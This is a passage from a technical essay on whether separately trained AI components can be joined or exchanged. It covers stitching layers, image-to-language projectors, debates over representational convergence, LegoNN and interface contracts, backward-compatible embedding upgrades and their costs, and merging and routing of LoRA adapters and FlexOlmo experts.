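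A trade in AI parts would rarely need unpaired translation, because a buyer who has two encoders can make as many matched examples as they like, and Dar says the problem is easy with pairs. Unpaired translation is most useful to people who have embeddings but neither the encoder nor the original texts, such as a thief with a stolen database. Jha and colleagues warn about this risk. For some pairs of encoders, they recovered information from as many as 80% of the emails in a small test, using only the embeddings.

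### Connecting an image encoder to a language model

Developers routinely join an image encoder to a language model using a small network called a projector. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of a picture, and the projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses to represent tokens. The language model can then process a photograph as if it were a few hundred extra words at the start of the request.

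If the encoder gives 1,024 numbers per patch and the language model uses 4,096 per token, a typical two-layer projector has about 21 million weights, or 0.3% of the number in a 7-billion-weight language model. Even a single linear layer can connect the two to some extent. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers used a linear map to connect frozen image encoders to frozen language models.

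To train a projector, developers need pictures with matching text, such as captions or questions and answers. They also need the language model's weights, because the training signal must pass through the model. In practice they often then fine-tune the language model as well, so the projector no longer joins two unchanged models.

Projectors are the best commercial evidence that parts from different makers can work together, but they are an easy case. The language model contributes broad abilities that the image encoder lacks, so even a rough connection is valuable. The developer also has to join the parts only once, before selling the finished model to everyone. If each customer joined their own parts, the connections would need to be much cheaper and more reliable.

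### Whether networks are converging

If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should become easier to join over time, even without anyone working on it. Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks get larger and train on more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

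The main evidence came from a test of neighbours. Take a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, an image encoder gives the k most similar pictures, and for its caption, a language model gives the k most similar captions. The score is the share of the two lists that overlap:

score = |N_image ∩ N_text| / k

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10. They found that better language models agreed more with image encoders.

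Koepke and colleagues argue that this set was too small to test the claim. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few vehicles, so both models will pick them as the closest matches to a photograph of a car. With millions of pictures, the image encoder finds cars in the same pose and the language model finds captions about the same model of car. When the researchers repeated the test with DINOv2 and a language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Adding candidates makes the test harder for any pair of models, but pairs that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

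The agreement between images and text held steady when k grew with the set, so that it always covered 1% of the candidates. Both kinds of model group cars together, but they arrange the cars within that group differently. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Newer language models also no longer follow the original trend when their ability is measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

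In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found another flaw, which is that several common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider representations leave more room for chance agreement. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, so the best score will be high partly by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this by shuffling one network's data so that its representations no longer belonged to the same inputs as the other's, then measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards overall similarity mostly disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

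Koepke and colleagues reply that these surviving neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the sample, so the agreement is again about broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) partly agrees with each side, arguing that networks come to share relations between items but not the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts four studies that use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models.

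Some of this conflict is about what "the same" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must decide which differences to ignore before they can judge the hypothesis. If they require equal distances, almost no two networks will count as identical. If they ignore any difference that an invertible linear map could remove, practically any two will, provided the representations have at least as many numbers as there are test inputs. For the same reason, a linear stitching layer that takes in 1,024 numbers can usually match 1,024 examples perfectly even if the two encoders have nothing in common, so only its results on new examples are informative.

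On the whole, the critics have the stronger case about images and text. Networks that handle the same kind of data do resemble each other, and stitching and translation work best between them. If networks agree on broad categories but not on details, that would also help explain why swapping encoders hurt performance relatively little with 20 broad groups but a lot with 1,000 categories, though the larger task may also have needed more anchors.

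### Similar geometry and working exchange

A high similarity score doesn't mean two parts will work together. Encoders A and B have identical geometry, so any measure that ignores rotation would give them a perfect score, yet the head failed on B. Average closeness can also mislead. When Jha and colleagues tried an older matching method on one pair of text encoders, the converted embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, but none was closest to the right text. Vec2vec's average was only slightly higher, at 0.87, but its embeddings were closest to the right text 95% of the time. Presumably this encoder's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even the wrong ones have a high cosine similarity.

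Parts can also work together without similar geometry. DINOv2 and a language model share fewer than 1 in 100 close neighbours in a large collection, but developers routinely connect image encoders to language models. The projector learns whatever conversion between the two spaces gives useful answers.

Success on one task does not prove that a join has preserved the information that other tasks need. A stitching layer could pass a test of telling airports from golf courses but lose the number of aircraft on the runway. A buyer who wants to count aircraft would have to test the joined system on that task, using pictures that the stitching layer was not trained on.

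## Agreed interfaces and the problem of updating a shared part

A stitching layer repairs a mismatch between two networks after training. Developers can also prevent the mismatch by agreeing, before training, on what will pass between the parts and what it will mean. Ordinary software depends on such agreements. For example, someone writing a calendar app doesn't need to know how a phone keeps time, because the app and the phone follow the same published rule for writing dates.

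### A vocabulary between encoder and decoder

Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) tried this with translation and speech recognition in *LegoNN*. Networks for these tasks usually have an encoder, which processes a German sentence or a recording, and a decoder, which writes the English text one token at a time. The decoder reads the encoder's hidden representations, so it normally works only with the encoder it was trained with.

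In LegoNN, the encoder instead outputs probabilities over a vocabulary that the designers choose in advance, such as speech sounds or pieces of words. At one position it might give 0.7 to "house", 0.2 to "home" and 0.1 to everything else. A decoder trained on this vocabulary should be able to use the output of any encoder that uses the same vocabulary.

The format alone doesn't guarantee this. If engineers trained the whole system only on the decoder's final answers, the encoder could end up using the slot for "house" to signal something unrelated, and its own decoder would learn the private code. Dalmia and colleagues prevent this with an extra training loss, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which compares the encoder's output directly with the correct text. Nobody has labelled which position should hold which word, so CTC adds up the probability of every arrangement that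 gives the correct text once repeats are merged and blanks removed:

L = −log Σ_Z Π_t P_t(z_t)

Here P_t(z_t) is the probability that the encoder gives to symbol z_t at position t, and the sum runs over every valid arrangement Z. Suppose the correct text is the single word "yes", and the encoder has two positions and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and a blank 0.4 at each. The valid arrangements are yes-yes (0.36), yes-blank (0.24) and blank-yes (0.24). Their probabilities add up to 0.84, so the loss is about 0.17. Training reduces the loss by moving probability towards "yes".

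With this loss, the encoder produces a rough translation by itself and the decoder improves it. In English-to-German translation, a LegoNN encoder alone scored 18.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. An encoder and decoder together scored 27.5.

A speech recording has many more time steps than its transcript has word pieces, so a decoder trained on translation would receive a much longer sequence than it was trained to handle. LegoNN's encoder therefore includes a length controller, which creates the desired number of new positions and computes each one from the whole input. In one speech system it shortened the sequence by a factor of 3.5, and in translation it doubled the length.

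The decoder also needs a way to take in probabilities. In the version that worked best for new tasks, each vocabulary entry has its own list of numbers, and the decoder receives the average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities. The decoder can therefore use the 0.2 chance of "home" as well as the most likely word.

### One decoder for three jobs

Dalmia and colleagues tested the extra loss by swapping encoders between separately trained English–German systems. When the systems were trained with the loss, the swap barely changed the score, from 29.2 to 28.7. Without it, the score fell from 29.2 to 0.0.

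Researchers took a decoder trained for German–English translation and attached it, unchanged, to two new encoders, one for Romanian and one for English speech from the European Parliament.

| Task | Ordinary system | New encoder with the German–English decoder | After further training together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 34.0 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Parliamentary speech (word errors, lower is better) | 18.4% | 18.4% | 16.1% |

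The Romanian dataset had only 610,000 sentence pairs, compared with 7.4 million for German, so the borrowed decoder had learned from much more English text. Reuse also cut the speech system's computing from 22 GPU-hours to 13. In another test, the researchers assembled a speech recogniser from three parts trained on different data: parliamentary speeches, TED talks and German–English translations. Its error rate was 19.0% as assembled and 14.8% after further training.

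Modularity slightly reduced performance on some tasks. The best LegoNN system scored 0.8 points below a non-modular one in English–German translation, but the two were about equal in speech recognition.

Choosing the vocabulary in advance is a bigger obstacle to a trade in parts. For the Romanian experiment, the researchers built one vocabulary from the text of both datasets. For the speech experiment, they derived 2,000 word pieces from the parliamentary text and trained the German–English decoder to use them. They could do this because they already knew what the decoder would later be used for, whereas a company selling decoders to strangers would have to guess.

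The vocabulary also limits what a later part can do. Word pieces record what somebody said but not their tone, emotion or identity, so a decoder can't get these from them. Dalmia and colleagues add that speech sounds chosen for audiobooks may not suit conversation well, because people hesitate and restart sentences. They expect choosing a vocabulary to get easier as speech and text models adopt the same large ones. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, for example, uses GPT-2's vocabulary. Images have no equally obvious vocabulary, and a list of words that covers people and signs may have no entry for a particular kind of hairline crack.

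### A public contract for hidden representations

Parts could also exchange hidden representations, which can carry details that no word captures, if makers agreed on what those representations mean. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes publishing a contract for this before anyone trains the networks. The contract would set the form of the "packet" of numbers that one network passes to another, the point in the computation where it passes the packet, what the packet must convey, and what the receiver must be able to do with it. Makers could still choose their own architectures and training methods.

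The contract applies to both the producer and the consumer of a packet. Let s be the state of affairs that a packet should convey, and Z_s the set of all packets that validly convey it. A producer meets the contract if it turns every input in state s into a packet in Z_s. A consumer meets it if, for every packet in Z_s and every permitted further input c, it returns the correct output F(s, c). Any conforming producer then works with any conforming consumer, even if they were developed independently. With 100 encoders and 300 heads, this means checking 400 parts against the contract instead of testing 30,000 possible pairs.

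Two parts can do the same job perfectly and still not be interchangeable. Bagheri's simplest experiment showed this with eight networks of 2,816 weights each. The largest DINOv3 has about 2.5 million times as many. Each network received two keys with their values and had to return the value for one key, passing a packet of four numbers along the way. All eight did this perfectly. Bagheri had trained four of them only on the task, and the other four also to give their packets a shared public meaning. When networks in the same group exchanged packets, accuracy stayed at 100% for those with the shared meaning but fell to 36% for the others.

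A packet could pass this test just by containing the final answer. To rule that out, Bagheri gave the sender two numbers, s (from 0 to 3) and r₁, and had it pass on their sum modulo 4, so that 0 follows 3. The receiver got a third number, r₂, to add only after that, so the sender could not know the final answer. For example, if s is 3 and r₁ is 2, the sender should pass on 1, and if r₂ is then 3, the answer is 0. Bagheri scored the exchanges on a scale where 1 means the receiver did as well as in its own normal run and 0 means it did as badly as with corrupted input. Packets from other networks scored 0.84, and deliberately corrupted packets scored 0.05.

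The contract also worked between image networks trained at different times. Bagheri trained ten networks of one design, then ten of another without access to the first ten, and tested 200 swaps on small photographs from 100 categories. In both directions, the average result came within 0.03 of an ideal reference packet, the limit set for success. However, Bagheri had amended the test plan after examining one pair and had used some of the test images in earlier work.

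A separate test with eight image networks was less encouraging for replacing a part. It compared packets from other networks with each receiver's own. The receivers' score fell from 0.48 to 0.36 in one direction and rose from 0.39 to 0.47 in the other. A new encoder that meets the contract may therefore still make the buyer's product worse.

Bagheri also tested what happens when a contract leaves something out. Each network had to remember four facts, but the contract gave a public meaning to only three of them. Receivers read those three correctly from another network's packet about 95% of the time, but the fourth only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing among four possibilities. Each network could still recover the fourth fact from its own packets. For a shared image encoder, this suggests that a contract covering people and signs wouldn't make information about cracks exchangeable,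 even if every encoder contained it. Whoever writes the contract would have to anticipate what later customers need, much as the designers of LegoNN's vocabulary did.

Nobody has shown that a network meets all the requirements of such a contract, because they apply to every valid packet and tests can cover only some. When Bagheri altered packets in ways that left their public meaning practically unchanged, receivers made larger errors, though Bagheri hadn't established that the altered packets were valid. The experiments also didn't cover outside companies building to the standard, different versions of a contract working together, or the cost of maintaining a contract. Extending the idea to large pretrained models, whose representations are used for almost anything, is still an open problem.

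### Standards that people already use

The AI industry has successful interface standards, but they don't do what Bagheri proposes. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a file format that Microsoft and Facebook introduced in 2017. It records a network's operations, its weights, and the size and type of its inputs and outputs, so an engineer can train a network with one company's software and run it with another's. But the file doesn't specify what an encoder's output numbers mean, so two encoders can have valid ONNX files and still need different heads.

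Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to standardise how AI applications connect to outside tools and data. A tool provider publishes each tool's name, inputs and a description in ordinary language. A warehouse might offer a tool called "count_people" that takes a camera's number and returns a total. The model uses the description to determine when to call the tool, and the application sends the request in a standard form. The developer can later replace the counting network behind the tool, or the language model that calls it, without converting any hidden representations.

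This is a real form of interchangeability, and it may be enough for a people counter. Bagheri accepts that conventional data formats may be better for fully symbolic information, such as a total. But the tool returns only a finished answer, so another company can't attach a damage detector to the counter's intermediate representation.

### Why models pass each other text

Language models mostly exchange text because they can all read and write it. A developer can pass one model's answer to another without access to either model's weights, which is essential when both are available only as online services. People can also read the messages and check them for mistakes. Text doesn't depend on the size of a model's hidden layers, so it can remain the interface through many generations of models.

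However, text can carry much less information than a model's internal representation. A representation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). Much of the representation may be redundant or useless to the receiver, so the real loss may be smaller than these figures suggest. But choosing a token also discards the alternatives, such as the possible rock that the perception module left out in the driving example. LegoNN's probabilities would preserve that uncertainty. Careful wording can also preserve some of it ("probably a bag, possibly a rock"), but it makes the message longer.

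Longer messages take longer to write because a language model produces one token after another. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token report takes ten seconds to write, and the next model must then process it. In a chain of five such models, the writing alone takes 50 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for research or a video script, but not for braking a vehicle.

Text is also easy to misunderstand, as in the example of the traveller who wanted to get from Venice to Paris. Developers accept this because the models at both ends are general enough to handle loosely specified messages. Text is therefore the easiest interface for joining AI systems, but it works best when the models are fairly general, which is a difficulty for a forecast about narrow ones.

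### Changing anything changes everything

Improving one part of a modular system may break its connection to the others, even if that connection was perfect before. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They attributed it to entanglement, which means that a trained model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how the model should use all the others.

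Improving a shared part can therefore harm the systems that use it. Suppose a people detector finds only 90 of every 100 people in a crowd, and the warehouse corrects for this by dividing its counts by 0.9. The supplier then releases a better detector that finds all 100, and the warehouse's system starts reporting 111, even though the detector's output is still a whole number in the same format. A trained head can learn many such corrections from its examples, perhaps without anyone knowing they exist.

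*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at LinkedIn, where embeddings of members and jobs feed models for job recommendations, recruiters' messages and other products. A new version of the embeddings may be incompatible with the old one. Because computing capacity is limited, LinkedIn usually has to retire the old version when it deploys a new one, and teams that use the embeddings must retrain their models first. The change can take months or even quarters, although one company controls both sides of the interface.

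### Making a new encoder fit the old one

One remedy is to make the new embeddings work wherever the old ones did. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) defines an update as backward-compatible if the new model's embeddings can retrieve information from the old model's embeddings. Otherwise, the owner of a search system has to run every stored document through the new encoder, which is called backfilling.

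In backward-compatible training, engineers add compatibility to the new encoder's goals. For example, they can require a frozen old head h to work on the new encoder E′ as well as training a new head h′:

total loss = loss(h′(E′(x))) + λ · loss(h(E′(x)))

λ sets how much weight training gives to compatibility. If it is too low, the old head fails, but if it is too high, keeping the old arrangement of information may cancel some of the new encoder's improvements. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) also points out that this kind of training can't be applied to a finished model. The developer would have to retrain the model from scratch, and a customer who buys an encoder can't make that decision.

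LinkedIn's remedy is simpler. Liu and colleagues train a linear map that turns each new embedding into an approximation of the old one, so older models can keep running without retraining. In their tests, including live tests with users, the approximations worked as well as the real old embeddings. But the map only preserves the old performance, so a team that wants the benefit of the new embeddings still has to retrain its model.

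Search tolerates less error, because the right document has to be closer to the query than huge numbers of wrong ones. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of upgrading the encoder behind a search index. In one typical case, the old encoder placed 83% of the relevant passages in its top ten results and the new one placed 88%. The researchers tried five kinds of stitching layer to convert the new encoder's queries to work with the old index. The best reached only 64% of the new encoder's performance, far worse than not upgrading. Only one pair of encoders, two sizes from the same family, did better than the old system, and the gain was too small to count as an improvement.

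Developers of these layers usually report how much of the new encoder's performance a layer retains. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because the owner already has the old system. In their example, a layer that retained 94% of the new encoder's performance would sound good but still perform worse than the old encoder.

A better method lets the old index suggest some candidates for each search, encodes any that are still missing from the new index, and ranks them with the new encoder. The system then gives nearly the new quality while the rest of the work continues in the background. If there are N documents and each search brings up K candidates, the expected share that the system must encode to answer m searches is at most

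1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With a million passages, 50 candidates per search and about 7,000 searches, the predicted share is 29%. The measured share was 25–27%, because some passages come up in many searches. The owner still has to encode every document before shutting down the old index. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reusing the old index only changes when the owner does that work.

Other researchers have improved the transition, but their methods still require re-encoding the whole collection. *PoTAS* (2026) converts the stored embeddings to the new form, instead of converting queries to the old one, and then replaces them one by one with embeddings from the new encoder. *RELAY* (2026) trains the new query encoder first, so that searches improve before the documents are re-encoded in one full pass through the collection.

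### Apple's adapters

A shared part can also cause version lock-in, where everything built on it works with only one version. On version 26 of Apple's operating systems, developers can specialise the built-in language model with an adapter of about 160 megabytes. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter fits one version of the model. Developers whose customers have different versions must train an adapter for each version, and Apple tells them to check every adapter's quality and safety.

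Apple has since ended this arrangement. Version 26.0.0 of its training toolkit is the last, and it doesn't work with version 27 of the operating systems. When a developer asked about a replacement in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Developers can still keep their training examples and tests.

Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes a looser connection, a common protocol that lets an app use Apple's own model, cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, or any other model whose provider follows it. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) reports that developers can call the outside models through the same programming interface as Apple's. The app sends prompts and receives answers, so it can switch models without converting any weights.

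Developers still have to retest their prompts when the model changes. When Apple changed its built-in model with version 26.4, it told developers to test their prompts with the new one. A prompt that reliably produced a short, polite reply from the old model might produce a different one from the new model. But rewriting a prompt is usually much easier than retraining an adapter, which is a good reason to prefer the looser connection of a prompt even if it is somewhat less accurate.

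### A billion documents and 300 models

The computing cost of an update can be surprisingly small. Google sells two text encoders that both output 3,072 numbers by default. Google's *Embeddings* warns that the two are incompatible and that customers who upgrade must re-embed all their data. Suppose a company has a billion documents averaging 500 tokens, or 500 billion tokens in total. OpenRouter's page *Google: Gemini Embedding 2 (batch)* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens for the newer encoder when the customer can wait for the results:

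500,000 million tokens × $0.10 = $50,000

Even at $0.15 per million tokens, the price that Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* gave for the older encoder, the bill would be $75,000. Documents as long as LinkedIn's job postings and profiles, which average 2,000–3,000 tokens, would cost about $250,000 to embed at the lower price. The company would also need to store both sets of embeddings during the change. With 3,072 four-byte numbers per embedding, the second set would take about 12 terabytes, which is not much for a company of this size.

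Now suppose that 300 models in the company use these embeddings, for jobs such as spotting fraud and sorting complaints. For each one, an engineer has to retrain the head, choose new thresholds, compare the results with the old ones, investigate any group of customers who are worse off and release the new version. If this takes two weeks of work at $100 an hour, each model costs $8,000:

300 models × 80 hours × $100 = $2.4 million

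This is 48 times the cost of re-embedding the documents, and the two would be equal only if each model took about 100 minutes. The two-week figure is an assumption, and a company with good automated tests, or coding agents to do the routine work, could spend much less. A model that helps doctors or approves loans could take far longer, because people outside the engineering team may also have to approve the change.

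The company also has to pay this again for every incompatible version. If the supplier releases one a year, the company must either spend $2.4 million annually to retrain all 300 models or leave some on the old encoder and pay to run both. A map like LinkedIn's would let it retrain only the 20 models that gain most from the new encoder, for $160,000, and run the other 280 on approximations of the old embeddings.

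## Many specialists built on one base model

Developers can avoid most of the trouble of fitting parts together by building every specialist from the same trained weights. Two specialists made from one base model have the same layers, and before fine-tuning, the 17th number in a representation means the same thing in both. Such reuse is already common. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters.

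### A small change to a large matrix

Most of these adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of grids of weights called matrices, and each layer multiplies its input x by several of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product is a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B turns them into a correction to the layer's output. Despite this restriction, *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes LoRA as competitive with full fine-tuning, presumably because the base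 model already has most of the abilities the task needs.

Adapting four such matrices in each layer of a 32-layer model adds about 16.8 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 34 megabytes. A base model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so a company could store about 400 adapters in the space needed for a second copy of the base model.

An engineer can also add BA into W permanently. The specialist then runs as fast as the base model, but each specialist needs its own full copy. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, keep the two apart, using the fact that

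W′x = Wx + BAx

If 50 customers send requests at once, each for a different adapter, the server computes Wx for all 50 together, then computes each customer's BAx separately, which takes under 1% as much arithmetic per matrix. The server keeps all the adapters in ordinary memory and copies only the ones it needs to the graphics processor (GPU), using the queue of waiting requests to fetch the next ones early. With this method, one GPU can serve thousands of adapters. The method handled up to four times as many requests as an existing system with basic adapter support. A company can therefore offer a separate specialist to each of thousands of customers without running thousands of models.

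### Adding the changes together

Users often want several specialities at once. The approach that takes the least compute is merging, which adds up or averages the specialists' changes to the base model, as in Raffel's formula. But specialists may need different values for the same weight. Suppose fine-tuning for contracts raises a weight by 0.20, fine-tuning for poetry lowers it by 0.15, and fine-tuning for chemistry raises it by 0.02. Adding the changes raises the weight by 0.07, which suits neither contracts nor poetry.

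A popular method called TIES tries to resolve such conflicts. It discards the smallest changes, picks the sign with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. Here it would raise the weight by the full 0.20, which preserves the contract specialist's change but moves the weight in the opposite direction to the poetry specialist's change.

Sign conflicts are a poor guide to whether a merger will work. Cao, Ran and colleagues drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 public adapters for one base model and merged each group (*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, 2026). Only one group stayed within 10% of the original specialists' performance, and in two-thirds of the groups the worst loss was over 30%. Failure depended mainly on which tasks were in the group, and hardly at all on the merging method. Differences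 between the specialists' internal representations predicted failure much better than conflicts between their weight changes, which barely predicted it.

The LoRA formula suggests why. After merging two adapters, a layer's output is

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

If x comes from a contract and the second adapter is for poetry, the last term is a correction meant for poetry. The correction does no harm if the poetry adapter hardly responds to contracts, so that A₂x is close to zero. If the adapter responds strongly, the correction can ruin the answer even when no two weight changes have opposite signs.

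The damage can also vary widely between tasks. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight specialists made from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. On a small test of identifying what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### How many specialists can be merged

In several experiments, adding specialists to a merger made it worse. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested adapters that each stored different documents. The researchers always merged the adapters that held the needed information, so choosing the wrong ones could not explain a failure. Answers were best with one adapter and got steadily worse as the number rose to five. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) found the same trend with three merging methods.

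Other results look much more favourable. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine subjects, using base models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The average prediction error closely followed

error = L + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, L is the error that remains however many are merged, A determines how much error merging can remove, and b is a small adjustment. Each added specialist reduced the error, but by less than the one before. Six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement that nine gave. Larger base models had lower errors and needed fewer specialists to get close to their limit.

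These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's skill survives merging. Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged over random sets of specialists, so a set of one might be a biology specialist tested on algebra. As k rises, the set is more likely to include the algebra specialist, and the average can improve even if merging erodes more of that specialist's skill. The main specialists in Wang, Gu and colleagues' study were also easy to combine, since one team had trained them all with the same settings, on mathematics, science and code.

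*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains from merging adapters stopped at about four to six. With one method that searches for good combinations, the score on a mathematics test was 10.1 with two adapters, 16.2 with four and 15.0 with ten. Merging can still be useful below that limit. A small model with one adapter scored 49.2 on a chemistry test, and merging adapters for physics, chemistry and biology raised this to 59.1. Adding finance and medicine adapters lowered it to 58.4.

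### Recycling what strangers have shared

The experiments most relevant to the Lego forecast use specialists that strangers made for their own purposes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and tested them on 16 general benchmarks. Only a quarter of these versions beat their own base model, which isn't surprising, because people make specialists for particular jobs, not for general tests. Merging all 12 with the simplest method gave a model about 1% better than the base. Two more elaborate methods gave models 2.4% and 5.4% worse than the base.

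*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Raffel, who had proposed the ecosystem of specialists in 2023, was a co-author. The team gathered 958 adapters that users had uploaded for the same Llama model and tried to use them on 62 new tasks, each with 100 labelled examples. Their methods used those examples to decide how much of each adapter to include.

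The merged adapters often beat the base model, but they gave little or no consistent improvement over training a new adapter on the same 100 labelled examples. When the researchers included that new adapter in the merge, it hardly mattered which public adapters they combined it with, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well as real ones. The small benefit of merging therefore probably came from reducing overfitting to the few examples, rather than from anything the public adapters had learned.

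This is a serious problem for the idea that a public collection becomes more valuable to everyone as it grows. The collection can still be useful, since a user whose task closely matches an existing adapter can download that one. Liu and colleagues also found that knowledge did transfer when they trained their own adapters on highly relevant tasks. Either the public collection mostly lacked relevant adapters, or the methods couldn't find them.

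Makers could design specialists to merge well, but this may conflict with making them good on their own. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) trained image specialists for 256 steps and for 2,048. The longer training raised their average accuracy before merging from 88.4% to 90.0%, but with three common merging methods, the merged model's accuracy was about 3% lower than when the specialists were trained for 256 steps. A seller whose customers compare specialists one at a time would choose the longer training.

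*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) gives the best reason for optimism about merging. It adapted five specialists before merging them so that they would interfere less. On two families of models, the merged model scored 3–5% above the specialists' average, and in one family it beat every specialist at that specialist's own task. This suggests that the losses in other experiments aren't inevitable, but someone has to prepare the specialists first, and few people who upload an adapter have any reason to do so.

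### Choosing a specialist for each request

A system can also keep the specialists separate and use a router to choose among them. A simple router embeds each request and picks the specialist whose training examples have the closest average embedding. Other routers choose again for every token, and sometimes in every layer. If a customer writes a complaint in Spanish about a software licence, a per-request router must choose between the Spanish adapter and the legal one, while a per-token router can use both.

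Choosing one adapter for each input avoids interference between adapters. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) tested a model that describes human movements in words. The model scored 30.8 on a measure of caption quality when it used one adapter per input, compared with 17.5 when it used a weighted merger of the best two.

But a router can choose badly. In *FlexOlmo*, an experiment with separately trained specialists, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model to pick the specialist for each question. The system scored 41.5 on mathematics with one language model as the router and 21.5 with another, even though the specialists were the same.

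*A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for routing among specialists that different people trained independently. According to Microsoft's summary, it covers 29 methods, most of which fall into four groups. Some train a classifier to recognise which specialist suits a request. Some compare embeddings, as in the simple router. Some work out the routing from the specialists themselves, without training a router. Others learn from examples of the buyer's own task which specialists to use.

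The survey could not establish which method works best, because researchers had developed most of the methods within about a year, had rarely compared them with one another, and had often tested them in different ways. It found that the methods differ greatly in the data they need. Some need the specialists' training data, which people usually don't upload and may not be allowed to share. Others need every contributor to carry out an extra training step or provide statistics about their data. A router for the adapters already on public sites can't depend on having any of these.

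The collection also keeps growing. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) points out that trained routers are tied to a fixed set of adapters, so somebody must update the router whenever a new adapter arrives. Methods without a trained router avoid these updates, and would suit an open market better if they chose adapters equally well.

### Training on private data, then joining

Shi and colleagues designed *FlexOlmo* for organisations that want to improve a shared model but can't share their data. They began with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second set of weights, called an expert, beside part of every layer. The owner freezes the public model's weights and trains only the expert and a small piece of the router. Since every expert is trained to work alongside the same frozen model, the experts should also work alongside each other. The owners then send their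 experts to the organiser, who combines them into a mixture of experts without further training.

The router can also be assembled from separate pieces. Each expert i has a list of numbers rᵢ, which starts as the average embedding of documents from its owner's data. For a token with representation x, the expert's score is

rᵢ · x + bᵢ

and the router uses the experts with the highest scores. During training, each expert competes only with the public model and never with the other private experts. The researchers therefore made bᵢ negative, so that an expert must beat the public model by a clear margin before the router prefers it.

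The researchers tested this with a public model and experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The public model averaged 36.9 across a range of tests, the best earlier method of combining specialists averaged 43.4, and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. Experts trained without the frozen public model beside them scored only 38.8 when combined, so most of the gain came from training the experts to be combined. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore sacrificed some performance, but not enough to rule out the approach.

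An owner can later withdraw their data by having the expert trained on it removed. Removing the news expert from a larger version of the model made it worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. No other expert had trained on the news data, so nothing learned from it remained. This is good evidence for the accountability that Microsoft's researchers hoped modular models would provide.

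Sharing an expert can still reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. The mathematics specialist on its own nearly did so for 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo for 0.7%, and a model that had never seen them for 0.1%. The researchers recommend extra privacy protection during training for sensitive data. Their "private" datasets were stand-ins, so they haven't shown that hospitals or publishers would cooperate.

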